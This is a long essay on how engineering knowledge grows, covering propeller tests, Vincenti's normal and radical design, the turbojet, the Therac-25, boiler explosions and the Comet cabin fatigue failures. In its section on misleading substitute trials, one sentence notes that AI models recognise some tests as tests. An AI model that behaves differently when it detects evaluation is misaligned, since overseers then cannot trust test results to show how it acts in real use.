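The charts gave designers no reason to expect the same trends in a very different propeller. Designers could read values between pitch ratios of 0.5 and 0.9 fairly safely, but going beyond the tests was riskier, especially at high speed. In the worked example, the blade tips move through the air at about 200 metres per second, roughly 60 per cent of the speed of sound. As engines became more powerful, tips came close to the speed of sound and efficiency fell sharply, because the effect of air compression, which Durand had left out, was no longer small. This is a practical example of Bunge's objection to working rules, and Durand partly met it by saying what he had ignored.

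Measurements made without a full theory can also help produce one. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used the Stanford results to study the stream of air that a propeller throws backwards. It plotted the speed of that stream against the speed of the blade tips, both as multiples of the flight speed. Although nobody had designed the tests to find such a relationship, the points fell on a straight line within the range of normal flight, with a slope that depended chiefly on the effective width of the blades.

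### Proposing blindly and choosing unsurely

In the last chapter of *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, Vincenti fitted his case studies into a general model of how engineering knowledge grows. He based the model on the work of the psychologist Donald Campbell, who held that every real gain in knowledge comes from some form of "blind variation and selective retention". In engineering, designers propose variations, try them out, and keep what works.

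A designer is "blind", in Vincenti's sense, when existing knowledge is not enough to tell which proposal will work. McCarty (2003), in *17.249 the blind man's knowing*, a message to an email list for humanities scholars, passes on Vincenti's comparison with a blind man walking down an unfamiliar street with a cane. The man cannot see where the street goes, but he does not move at random, because he has a purpose and learns from each tap. Vincenti later replaced "blind" with "unforesighted", according to AcaWiki's *The retractable airplane landing gear and the Northrop "anomaly"*, a summary of his article about landing gear.

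In that article, Vincenti examines the choice between fixed wheels and wheels that fold away in flight to reduce drag. Folding wheels look like the obvious choice now, but he found that textbook writers did not know which solution was best. The Northrop company kept its wheels fixed and put streamlined covers over them, and several other manufacturers also tried various kinds of cover. Northrop's choice became an anomaly only after the industry had settled on folding gear.

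Designers also have to choose among the proposals, and Vincenti called the uncertainty in this step unsureness. A trial may rank two designs wrongly because the measurements are poor or the trial differs from real use. Better instruments and theories reduce unsureness over time. Vincenti did not think blindness declines as reliably. Designers of a mature device know much more than their predecessors, but the easy improvements are gone and the remaining ones are harder to foresee.

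The model describes the propeller work reasonably well, although Durand and Lesley did not choose a winner. They spread their variations evenly across the range of designs, measured them all and left the choice to each airplane's designer. The model is weaker as an account of what makes engineering special, because Campbell meant it to cover all knowledge, and scientists propose and reject ideas too. Vincenti suggested that engineers differ in keeping ideas that help them build something that works, and in using vicarious trials, such as models and simulations, to avoid building every candidate. Scientists also use models and simulations, so the first difference is more convincing.

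### The Wright brothers and the French

Vicarious trials matter most when direct trials are expensive or dangerous. Bradshaw and Lienert, in *The Invention of the Airplane*, count at least 100 different designs that people built and tested between 1799 and 1909, often at great expense and sometimes with the death of the pilot. They describe progress outside the Wright brothers' work as slow and sporadic.

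Wilbur and Orville Wright began with gliders. In 1901, their new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. The calculation was a vicarious trial, and its result was wrong. They then built a small wind tunnel in their workshop in Dayton, Ohio, instead of trying another glider. In a few weeks that autumn, they tested up to 200 miniature wings of different curvatures and proportions. They designed their 1902 glider from the results, and its lift was close to what they expected. They later calculated the shape of their propellers by treating the blade as a wing that moves along a spiral.

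French builders who took up the problem at about the same time did little theoretical analysis. In Vincenti's account, they had scraps of information about the Wrights, their own ideas of what might work, and what they had learned from flying. They could choose among designs only by flying them, so each bad idea could wreck an airplane. Louis Blériot built one machine with its tail in front and another with one set of wings behind the other, and he crashed repeatedly before his eleventh type crossed the English Channel in 1909.

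The comparison supports Vincenti's claim that vicarious trials speed up selection, but it doesn't isolate them as the cause. The Wrights also made far more direct trials than most of their rivals, including hundreds of glides in 1902 over the sand at Kitty Hawk, where a fall was less likely to kill them. They also thought harder about control than the French did. The French method did work in the end. Blériot's Channel airplane had its engine in front and tail behind, as most later propeller airplanes did, while designers soon gave up the Wrights' tail-first layout. The Wrights' tunnel measured lift and drag but couldn't show how stable an airplane pilots would want, which engineers learned only after many more years of flying.

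### When a substitute misleads

Two vicarious trials can disagree, as they did for two triangular wings that Vincenti's group tested. Puckett's theory favoured the wing with a forward ridge, but the wind-tunnel results did not. The two wings came from a family of 19 that the group tested at 1.53 times the speed of sound.

At supersonic speeds, a small disturbance affects only the air inside a cone trailing behind it, called the Mach cone. Moving the ridge of a triangular wing forward makes the ridge line slant back more sharply. In Puckett's theory, drag began to fall steeply once the ridge slanted back more sharply than the edge of the cone. The group had built two wings, one with its ridge slanted back less than the cone's edge and one with its ridge slanted back more. They expected friction to add to the drag of both, but they thought the wing with the forward ridge would still have less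 drag overall.

When it didn't, they estimated the friction for fully smooth flow and for fully turbulent flow over the wing, and added each estimate to Puckett's figure. The drag of the wing with the ridge halfway back was about midway between the two totals. The drag of the other wing was slightly above the total for fully turbulent flow. This pointed to the extra turbulence that the glycerin and talcum powder later showed.

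Puckett's equations helped to explain the pattern. Years of work at lower speeds had taught engineers that air next to a surface tends to stay smooth where the pressure falls towards the rear, and to become turbulent where it rises. According to Puckett's calculations, a forward ridge left a larger area behind it where the pressure rose. The same rise in pressure reduced the pressure drag.

The wind tunnel corrected the theory, but its models, with a span of six inches, were substitutes for large wings in open air. Vincenti stressed that the point where flow becomes turbulent depends on many things and is extremely hard to predict, so a large wing could have different areas of smooth flow from the models. He considered the results useful mainly for showing where engineers needed to do more research.

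A vicarious trial always leaves something out, and it misleads when the omission matters. Puckett knew he had left out friction, but some omissions are harder to notice. The fatigue test of the Comet airliner used a cabin section that earlier tests had strengthened, and AI models recognise some tests as tests.

### The Davis wing

Engineers can also get a good result from a vicarious trial without knowing why. David Davis, an American inventor with no formal training in engineering, designed a wing cross-section using his own formulas, which had little to do with any accepted theory of airflow. In 1937 Consolidated Aircraft had a model of his wing tested in the wind tunnel at the California Institute of Technology. The drag was so low that the researchers checked their equipment for faults, but they found none. Neither they nor Davis could explain the result.

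Consolidated used the wing anyway, first on a flying boat and then on the B-24 Liberator bomber, of which American factories built more than 18,000. The decision was reasonable because the company needed a wing with low drag, a respected laboratory had found one, and the company could check the result in flight without waiting for the explanation a physicist would have wanted.

Engineers later found a likely explanation, which was the same effect that had upset Vincenti's comparison. The pressure on Davis's wing fell gradually over an unusually long distance from the front edge, which would have kept more of the flow smooth. Davis hadn't aimed for this, and in Vincenti's terms his variation was almost completely blind.

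Until engineers knew which features of the curve mattered, however, they could not tell how far they could thicken the wing or how accurately a factory had to reproduce the curve. Rivets, joints, paint and dirt on a bomber probably disrupt the smooth flow that a polished model can maintain in a wind tunnel. The B-24 also had very long, narrow wings, which reduce drag whatever their cross-section. The bomber's long range is therefore weak evidence that Davis's profile worked in service as it had in the tunnel.

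## What separates normal design from radical design?

Consolidated's engineers couldn't explain the Davis wing, but almost everything else about their bomber was familiar. They knew that fixed wings would hold it up, that piston engines turning propellers would drive it, and that a tail would keep it steady. Designers of a new kind of machine have much less to rely on. Vincenti distinguished the two situations using two concepts, the operational principle and the normal configuration.

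### How a device works and what shape it takes

A device's operational principle, a term from Polanyi, is how its parts work together to fulfil its purpose. The software engineer Michael Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, explains it with a pendulum clock. A falling weight drives the gears that turn the hands, but a toothed wheel lets the gears advance only one tooth for each swing of the pendulum. Each swing takes almost the same time, so the hands show how much time has passed. Polanyi pointed out that a complete physical and chemical description of such an object would not show that it was a machine, or what it was for.

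The normal configuration is the general shape and arrangement that practitioners agree best embodies the operational principle. According to Spinardi and Slayton (2015), in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, long-range airliners have changed only incrementally in fifty years from one such configuration, which has a tube-shaped fuselage, swept wings and a mostly aluminium structure. The Wrights' airplane had the same operational principle as an airliner but a different configuration, with its elevator, which tips the nose up or down, in front of the wings. An airship has a different operational principle, because it floats.

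In normal design, engineers take both the device's operational principle and its configuration as given. According to Vincenti, they know from the start how the device works, what features it usually has, and that a device designed along those lines will probably do its job. In radical design, the configuration, or even the operational principle, is largely unknown or untried. The designer "has never seen such a device before and has no presumption of success", and aims only to make something that works well enough to be worth developing.

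Normal design can still be inventive. Early pendulum clocks ran fast in winter and slow in summer because the pendulum changed length with the temperature, so clockmakers invented a pendulum that compensated for the change. A clock for use at sea was a more radical problem, because a pendulum can't keep time on a rolling ship. It needed a different principle, in which a spring swings a balance wheel back and forth.

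### Where the idea came from

Vincenti extended the idea of "normal technology" from the historian Edward Constant's *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). Constant used the phrase for the usual work of technological communities, which is to improve an accepted tradition or apply it under more demanding conditions. He adapted the idea from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn describes normal science as puzzle-solving that steadily extends scientific knowledge and does not aim at new kinds of fact or theory. He thought scientists turn to radically new theories after running into anomalies, which are observations the accepted theory can't accommodate.

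Engineers can also meet anomalies, for example when a device keeps breaking. But the piston engine was improving quickly when people began to work on the turbojet. Constant therefore introduced the term presumptive anomaly for a scientific reason to expect that the present kind of device will fail, or be outdone, under future conditions. Unlike Kuhn's anomalies, which scientists have already observed, a presumptive anomaly is a prediction and can be wrong.

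### Why anyone wanted a turbojet

Before the turbojet, an aircraft engine designer could assume that the engine would burn gasoline in cylinders on a four-stroke cycle. A powerful engine would have its cylinders in a circle if it was air-cooled and in straight banks if it was liquid-cooled. The designer had to make the engine lighter, more powerful or more economical.

Aerodynamic research in the 1920s suggested that streamlined airplanes could fly much faster than existing ones, especially at high altitude, where thin air causes less drag. The propeller would then become the obstacle. Its tips move forwards with the airplane while also going round, so their speed through the air is

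√(V² + (πnD)²)

where V, n and D have the same meanings as in the advance ratio. The tips of the 2.5-metre propeller in the earlier worked example move at about 200 metres per second when the airplane flies at 50. If the airplane flies at 500 miles per hour, or about 224 metres per second, and the propeller turns at the same rate, the tip speed is nearly 300 metres per second. That is about the speed of sound at 33,000 feet. Turning the propeller more slowly helps only partly, because the airplane's own speed remains in the sum. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Gas Turbine Propulsion* names the same effect as a limit on the speed of modern propeller aircraft.

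The alternative was a gas turbine. In this engine, a compressor squeezes air into a chamber where fuel burns, and the hot gas expands through a turbine that drives the compressor. A turbojet sends the gas out the back as a jet, which pushes the airplane forward. Engineers had tried to build gas turbines for decades, but the compressor used up nearly all the power the turbine produced.

Suppose an engine compresses air to four times atmospheric pressure and heats it to about 780°C. A perfect compressor would need about 140 kilojoules per kilogram of air, and a perfect turbine would produce about 345. If both are 60 per cent efficient, the compressor needs about 235 and the turbine produces about 207, so the engine can't keep itself running. If both are 80 per cent efficient, the compressor needs about 175 and the turbine produces about 276, which leaves about 100 kilojoules to propel the airplane.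 In 1926 Alan Griffith, of the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Britain, argued that compressors and turbines were inefficient because their blades were stalled, like a wing tilted too steeply. He proposed shaping the blades as small wings. Aerodynamics therefore gave engineers reason to doubt the propeller's future and to reconsider the gas turbine.

The presumptive anomaly depended on speed. If an engine takes in m kilograms of air per second at the flight speed V and expels it at speed W, its thrust is m(W − V), ignoring the small mass of the fuel. The useful power is thrust times V, and the engine gives the air ½m(W² − V²) of energy per second. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of that energy that moves the airplane:

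2V / (V + W)

A turbojet with a jet speed of 500 metres per second has a propulsive efficiency of 57 per cent at a flight speed of 200 metres per second but only 18 per cent at 50. Even a working turbojet would have been a poor engine at the speeds of most airplanes in the 1920s.

### What Whittle and von Ohain had to find out

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force cadet, wrote a thesis in 1928 about flying at 500 miles per hour in thin air. In 1929 he thought of using a gas turbine to produce a jet instead of turning a propeller. The Air Ministry consulted Griffith, who thought the scheme unworkable, although he believed in gas turbines for driving propellers. Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930 and let it lapse in 1935 for lack of money. In 1936 he and his backers founded a company, Power Jets, and hired British Thomson-Houston, a maker of steam turbines, to build the engine.

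Hans von Ohain, a physicist at Göttingen in Germany, developed the idea independently. He paid a car mechanic, Max Hahn, to build a model in the mid-1930s. The model couldn't run without its starter motor, and much of the fuel burned outside the combustion chamber. The aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel hired both men in 1936.

They could all borrow from existing machines, but only up to a point:

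| Part of the engine | What engineers could borrow | What they still had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor | Blowers that force extra air into piston engines | How to get a much higher pressure from one stage without losing efficiency |
| Combustion chamber | Burners for boilers and furnaces | How to keep a fierce flame steady in a fast stream of air and a small space |
| Turbine | Steam turbines, and small turbines that ran on piston-engine exhaust | How to design light blades that could survive the heat and the spinning |
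| Whole engine | Tests of each part | Whether the parts would work together at every speed |

Some of the borrowed knowledge was wrong for the new machine. The steam-turbine engineers assumed that the gas pressure between the fixed nozzles and the turbine blades was the same from root to tip. Whittle realised that the gas swirls there, so the pressure rises towards the tip, and that the blades needed more twist.

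Power Jets couldn't afford a separate test rig for each part, so Whittle tested the complete engine. It first ran on 12 April 1937 and accelerated out of control, even after he shut the fuel valve. Fuel had leaked into the engine and pooled before the start, and the engine kept speeding up until that fuel had burned. The turbine of a rebuilt version failed in May 1938, and a third version, with ten small combustion chambers, began running that October. Combustion remained a problem until 1940, when a burner from the Shell oil company that sprayed the fuel as a fine mist made the flame much steadier.

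Von Ohain, by contrast, postponed the problem of burning liquid fuel. He ran his first engine for Heinkel in 1937 on hydrogen, which burns easily, so that he could first show that the compressor and turbine worked together. His first engine for flight gave too little thrust, and he had to redesign it. The Heinkel He 178 flew with his engine on 27 August 1939, and a Gloster airplane flew with Whittle's on 15 May 1941. Both men could rebuild an engine after it failed on the test bench, which is not possible with every radical design.

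Constant rejected the idea that the turbojet was just a new combination of old ideas, and the fact that steam-turbine practice was misleading supports him. Engineers also couldn't have reached the turbojet by gradually varying a piston engine. *The structure of invention* (2016) criticizes theories of invention for not explaining much about how the root ideas of devices such as the turbojet and radar arise. Vincenti's model of variation and selection has the same gap. It explains well how Whittle got from one combustion chamber to the next, but explains less well where his first sketch came from.

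### Radical at one level and normal at the next

Normal and radical design can occur at any level of a project, from the overall layout down to a detail such as the cross-section of a wing. The He 178 was a fairly conventional airplane with a radical engine. Within the engine, the bearings and shafts were less novel than the combustion chamber.

A change at one level of a design often affects others, but designers sometimes contain a novelty so that the rest of the work can stay normal. *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, by Anke Van Gorp and Ibo Van de Poel, describes four Dutch projects, two of them radical. One of these was a family car that had to weigh no more than 400 kilograms, when European family cars usually weighed about 1,200. The team kept a standard engine but made the floor, side panels and doors very different from those of ordinary cars.

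The other radical project was a lightweight trailer for carrying sand, with a new loading system and a body of fibre-reinforced plastic. Existing rules for trailers were based on metal. In fibre-reinforced plastic, the fibres and the plastic carry different stresses, so a rule about "the stress in the material" has no clear meaning. The team used only the legal limits on weight and height from the official framework and relied on its own standards for everything else. The team took safety to mean that the trailer would not break, and neglected the cyclists and pedestrians it might hit.

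The engineers on the two normal projects, a chemical plant's piping and an arched bridge, based most of their safety decisions on laws and technical standards, but the bridge standards did not cover people climbing the arches. Four cases are too few to show how often this pattern holds. The car team also consisted mostly of students, so inexperience may partly explain why it relied on its own norms. The point about composites doesn't depend on the sample, because a standard written for one material may not make sense for another.

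### Jackson on unreliable software

Jackson uses Vincenti's distinction to explain why software fails so often. He argues that dependable engineering comes from communities that specialise in one class of product for a long time and build up normal designs for it. Civil engineers, for example, don't design cars. Software developers have specialised in theories, tools and programming languages, but much less in products that act on the physical world, such as the control software for a power station.

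Jackson's main example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Investigators later published a careful study of the accidents. Their diagrams used standard names for the physical parts, such as the turntable and the flattener, but the software's parts had no standard names. The investigators could recommend better documentation, testing and analysis, but they couldn't say how the software of a radiotherapy machine should normally be arranged, because no agreed arrangement existed. Jackson reports that newer machines were involved in very similar accidents nearly twenty-five years later.

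The Therac-25 also shows that a familiar product can contain radical design. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware that would block a dangerous beam whatever the software did. The Therac-25's designers removed much of this protection and relied on software instead. To hospitals it was the next model of a known machine, but it had a different kind of safety system.

Mannering, Hall and Rapanotti (2007), in *Towards Normal Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, likewise place software engineering closer to radical design. Jackson grants that some software has mature specialisms, including compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a computer, and file systems. If he is right, these should be more dependable than other software, but he gives no failure rates. As he notes, they are also easier to get right because their developers use them and can tell what is wrong, and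 because they don't have to deal with patients or machinery. His argument would be stronger if he compared equally difficult products with and without an established normal design. He would also need to compare the number of later radiotherapy accidents with the number of treatments, which he doesn't give.

### How sharp is the distinction?

Vincenti accepted that the distinction is hard to make at middle levels of novelty, and Jackson says that no design is radical in every respect. Karl Benz, for example, had already designed a successful gasoline engine before he patented his first car in 1886. The car's worst feature was its steering. Benz gave it a single front wheel, probably because he couldn't work out how to steer two, which have to turn through different angles on a bend. A builder of horse-drawn carriages had patented a solution some seventy years earlier, but Benz didn't know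 about it, so the steering was radical design for him.

Engineers and scholars can also differ on what the normal configuration is. Vincenti says that a designer of piston engines could assume ordinary tappet valves and ignore sleeve valves, in which a moving cylinder lining opens and closes the ports. But in Britain the Bristol company built more than 50,000 Hercules engines with sleeve valves. Van Gorp and Van de Poel treat the material as part of the configuration, which Vincenti did not do explicitly. By their definition, a plastic copy of a metal trailer would be a radical design.

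These are reasons to treat the distinction as a matter of degree, judged for each part of a device and for the people designing it. It is still useful, since Whittle clearly could take less for granted than a designer adding power to an existing piston engine.

Another criticism, that people can recognise radical design only afterwards, is true of some definitions. *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* defines radical innovations as those that allow "quantum leaps" in the technology, and nobody could have known in 1937 that Whittle's engine would lead to one. Vincenti's definition depends on what designers know at the start, so people can apply it before they see the result.

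Engineers can't always tell beforehand whether they know as much as they think. In June 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 pounds per horsepower, against about 1.1 for an aircraft piston engine, and thought it hardly feasible for airplanes. The turbojet-powered He 178 had already flown the previous August. The committee correctly saw the gas turbine as a radical design but misjudged what was possible. Experts can also make the opposite mistake and treat a design as normal when some condition has moved outside their experience. The turbojet's success also doesn't show how often presumptive anomalies prove correct, because historians tend to write about the ones that led to a successful device.

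### How a radical design becomes normal

Benz replaced the single front wheel with two in his 1893 car, after rediscovering the carriage builder's steering principle. Cars were an international industry by about 1905, but according to Jackson, car design did not become normal design until the 1920s. A product can therefore be on sale for decades before its makers agree on how to arrange its parts.

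The turbojet settled into a standard design faster than the car did. The first engines used different compressors. Whittle and von Ohain used a spinning disc that flings air outwards, while the German Jumo 004, the first turbojet in mass production, pushed the air straight back through rows of small blades. Embry-Riddle's *Turbojet Engines* says that the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter, which the Jumo 004 powered, and the British Gloster Meteor showed that turbines could overcome many of the speed limits of piston-engine airplanes. The straight-through arrangement became standard for large engines during the 1950s. Wartime governments, a kind of customer Benz did not have, paid for development. Much of it took place at established aero-engine companies, which already had test benches, skilled workers and suppliers.

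*Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations* (Cattani, 2024) treats the turboprop and the turbofan as further systemic innovations that Rolls-Royce made after the turbojet. A turboprop uses a gas turbine to drive a propeller, and a turbofan uses one to drive a large enclosed fan. An engineer who knew turbojets could reuse much of their knowledge of compressors and turbines in both.

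Once engineers agree on a configuration, it is worth collecting knowledge that depends on it. Jackson notes that the requirements for flying qualities that engineers had worked out by about 1940 applied to airplanes with a single straight-edged wing and a tail at the rear. That research took a quarter of a century, and few people would have paid for it if every airplane had a different layout. But such knowledge may no longer hold when the configuration changes. Swept wings, which jet engines made worthwhile, caused handling problems that engineers had to study afresh.

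### Which kind of design is it?

Engineers can ask these questions about any device before building it, including an AI system they want to align. Each level of the design needs a separate answer.

1. **Can the designers explain how the parts will work together to do the job, and has any device worked that way?** If not, the operational principle itself is in doubt.
2. **Do competing designers agree on the general arrangement?** Whittle and the makers of the Jumo 004 did not agree about compressors.
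3. **Do the parts have standard names and known ways of failing?** The physical parts of the Therac-25 had standard names, but its software did not.
4. **Can the designers say in numbers what counts as good enough?** Airplane builders could not do this for handling until they had measured what pilots wanted.
5. **Do existing tests and standards still make sense for this device?** A rule may use a term, such as the stress in the material, that no longer has a clear meaning.
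6. **Will the device operate within the conditions in which earlier ones worked?** If not, the designers need a theory that covers the new conditions, or trials in them.
7. **Does science give a reason to expect trouble that has not yet appeared?** Propellers worked well in the 1920s, but calculations showed that their tips would approach the speed of sound.
8. **If one part is unfamiliar, how much else depends on it?** The car team could keep a standard engine, but removing the Therac-20's protective hardware made patients' safety depend on the software.
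9. **How often have designers correctly predicted, before a trial, that a device of this kind would work?** Confidence alone is weak evidence, as the 1940 committee's estimate shows.

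## What does failure teach, and when does success mislead?

Henry Petroski, an American professor of civil engineering, spent much of his career studying how what engineers learn from a design that fails differs from what they learn from one that works. The New York Review of Books quotes him calling a single failure "a source of knowledge". Every design rests on assumptions, for example that a metal skin that holds a high pressure once will hold a lower pressure thousands of times. If the design fails, at least one of its assumptions was wrong. If it works, they may all be right, or one may be wrong in a way that use has not yet exposed.

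A failure doesn't show which assumption was wrong, and engineers may argue about that for years. Successes are also evidence, within the conditions in which they happened. Fifty years of carrying heavy trains shows that a bridge can carry those trains, but engineers go wrong when they take it as evidence about heavier trains, longer spans or stronger winds.

Petroski also argues, in *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), that a run of successes emboldens designers to try more daring projects, until a great failure takes everyone by surprise. Designers then become cautious, work from fundamentals and produce a new kind of design that succeeds, and their successors forget the caution. He thinks the pattern is ancient. In *Patterns of Failure* (2006), an article for the steel-construction institute AISC, he suggests that the success of the steep pyramid at Meidum encouraged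 Egyptian builders to make the one at Dahshur even steeper. The Dahshur pyramid's sides change from 54 to 43 degrees about halfway up, and the debris around its base suggests that part of it collapsed during construction.

John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, is the engineer who best fits Petroski's advice. When railways needed long bridges in the 1840s, the wind had already destroyed many suspension bridges. According to NASA (2013), British engineers took the lack of successful models as a reason to invent new kinds of bridge, which were often too expensive and soon obsolete. Stephenson's iron tubes over the Menai Strait were an example. Roebling studied the suspension bridges that had failed, decided that wind was the greatest danger to them, and added stiffening and diagonal cables to resist it.

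### How long it took to make boilers safe

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power at lower cost, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson describes what followed in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (reprinted in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021).

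Engineers quickly learned a great deal about steam engines, but the boilers were the part that exploded, and engineers knew little about how pressure built up inside them or how corrosion weakened them. They added safety valves to let out steam at dangerous pressures and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. They had designed these devices without understanding what went on in a boiler, and had assumed that operators would be careful and capable. Many operators had little training, and they could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

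Engineers had many failures to learn from. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848, about seven explosions a year. Owners and operators took most of the blame, and critics rarely questioned the engineer who had designed the engine. A parliamentary committee in Britain recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, but nobody put the recommendation into effect.

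In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, began a six-year study of boiler explosions. The federal government paid for the apparatus with its first research grant for technology. The Institute's reports corrected popular errors about steam and the causes of explosions, and gave guidelines for designing and building boilers. The Institute also asked Congress for laws that would include standards of knowledge and experience for engineers.

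Lawmakers in both countries first tried making owners compensate the families of passengers killed by negligence. These laws set no inspection rules and did not reduce explosions. In 1852, after more steamboat disasters, Congress passed a law that reduced steamboat accidents and created the first US agency to regulate private enterprise. The law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, which continued to explode.

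Britain began to enforce high standards for boilers in the later nineteenth century. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States, a difference Leveson attributes to the standards. She does not say how many boilers each country had, but the United States had only about twice as many people, so population explains little of the difference.

After an accident in 1906, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a five-person board, and the Massachusetts legislature endorsed the board's brief rules. One rule limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch. The society published its first Boiler Code in 1914, more than seventy years after the Franklin Institute's experiments and 62 years after the steamboat law. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, and several railroad managers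 wanted different inspection requirements. ASME also notes that the thousands of explosions in the nineteenth century had mostly local consequences, which may partly explain why the rules took so long.

Leveson calls trial and error a proven but very slow way to gain engineering knowledge, and wants engineers to look for the underlying theory early. She also compares Watt with Elihu Thomson, an inventor of the 1880s who thought high-voltage electricity dangerous but proposed safety devices instead of a ban. She finds Thomson's approach more practical. Boilers show a limit to this approach, because the safety valve and the lead plug were also safety devices, and they did not work while engineers misunderstood the danger.

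### The Comet's cabin

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. It cruised at over 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so the difference in pressure between the inside and outside of its cabin was greater, at 8.25 pounds per square inch, or about 50 per cent more than in other airliners. Each flight stretched the cabin once and then let it relax. Repeated loads can cause fatigue, in which cracks grow in metal even though each load is well below what would break it.

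On 10 January 1954 a Comet known as Yoke Peter broke up near the island of Elba, and all 35 people aboard died. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause, and it considered fatigue mainly in the wings. De Havilland modified the airplanes to address what the chairman of the Air Registration Board called "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet, Yoke Yoke, broke up at about the same height as Yoke Peter and about as long after leaving Rome, and crashed near Naples.

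The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, then decided to test a whole cabin. His staff put the cabin of Yoke Uncle, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, in a large tank. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin and let it out, while machinery bent the wings to imitate gusts. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that this was much safer than using air, because water hardly compresses. A cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed most of the evidence. After 1,830 simulated flights the cabin split, starting at the corner of a window.

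| Cabin | Pressurisations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | About 18,000 | Skin cracked at a window corner |
| Yoke Uncle, 1954 | 3,060 (1,230 in flight and 1,830 in the tank) | Split from a window corner |
| Yoke Peter, 1954 | 1,290 | Broke up near Elba |
| Yoke Yoke, 1954 | 900 | Broke up near Naples |

De Havilland had expected a cabin to last about 10,000 flights.

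The tank test showed that fatigue could burst a Comet, but the evidence that it had burst Yoke Peter came from wreckage recovered from the sea. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for radio aerials, and experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of one window. Paint marks and scratches on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had struck them while the wings were still whole, so the cabin had failed first.

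Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, was not entirely convinced. If 3,000 flights was an average life, he thought it improbable that two airplanes would fail at around 1,000. The investigators replied that cabins built to the same drawings differ widely, because the thickness of the metal and the details of the joints vary. At such high stresses, they expected the strongest cabin to last at least nine times as long as the weakest. Yoke Uncle had lasted only about 3.4 times as long as Yoke Yoke. The court accepted fatigue as the cause of the Elba accident, partly because the investigators had ruled out every alternative that anyone could name.

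### Why the 1953 test misled

De Havilland took testing seriously. Its engineers knew they were going beyond previous experience, and they designed the cabin for a higher pressure than any country required. They thought a cabin that survived twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue at the working pressure, and the Air Registration Board agreed. When people began to doubt this in 1953, the engineers repeatedly pressurised the front section of a cabin until it failed. It lasted 18,000 applications of pressure, which they regarded as proof that the cabin was safe by an ample margin.

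Unlike a real cabin, the section was 26 feet long, lacked some of the windows, and had a stiff wall closing its open end. The windows that mattered were close to that wall, and it changed the stresses around them. The court's expert advisers could not say whether this had made the section stronger or weaker.

The earlier tests had also changed the metal. Before the fatigue test, the engineers had raised the pressure in the same section above its working level about thirty times, up to twice that level. Later measurements suggest that twice the working pressure should have produced a stress of about 86,000 pounds per square inch at a window corner, although the metal breaks at about 65,000. The corner survived because aluminium alloy stretches permanently before it breaks, which passes some of the load to the metal around it.

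Engineers now generally think the test section lasted so long because, when the pressure fell, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the spot that had stretched. Each later pressurisation had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull the corner apart, so cracks started much later. The airliners had gone through milder tests, such as one in November 1953 that raised the pressure in Yoke Peter to 11 pounds per square inch. De Havilland's earlier strength test had therefore made the section a poor substitute for the airliners in a fatigue test.

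The engineers had also tested only one section, which lasted 18,000 pressurisations. A cautious designer who knew how widely cabins vary might have divided that number by nine to get a safe life of 2,000 flights. Yoke Yoke lasted fewer than 1,000, so variation between cabins does not explain the whole error.

A better estimate of the stress would have given an earlier warning. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. The peak at the edge of the metal, where cracks start, was probably over 40,000. The court did not blame De Havilland, because the firm had followed what engineers then considered good practice. After the Elba accident, its designers still thought that the successful test of 18,000 pressurisations had ruled out a cabin failure, so the investigation concentrated on other causes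 while the Comets went back into service.

The Comet was a safe-life design. In this approach, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, designers give each critical part a safe number of flights or hours. After the accidents, de Havilland redesigned the cabin with thicker skin, and the Comet 4 entered service in 1958. Manufacturers began fatigue-testing complete cabins in water tanks, using a different specimen from the one they tested for strength. Designers also increasingly arranged structures so that a cracked part would not bring down the airplane before inspectors found it, which reduced their reliance on predicting exactly when a crack would start.

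### A major bridge failure every thirty years

In 1977 Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, and his adviser A. C. Walker published a study of structural accidents. According to Brady's *The 30 Year Failure Cycle*, they examined 143 accidents and found a pattern in several famous bridge failures. Each bridge was of an accepted type and failed because of a factor that had mattered little in earlier, smaller examples.

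| Bridge | Year | Type | What caused the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | Beams buckled sideways |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Truss | Force of the wind |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Large steel struts buckled |
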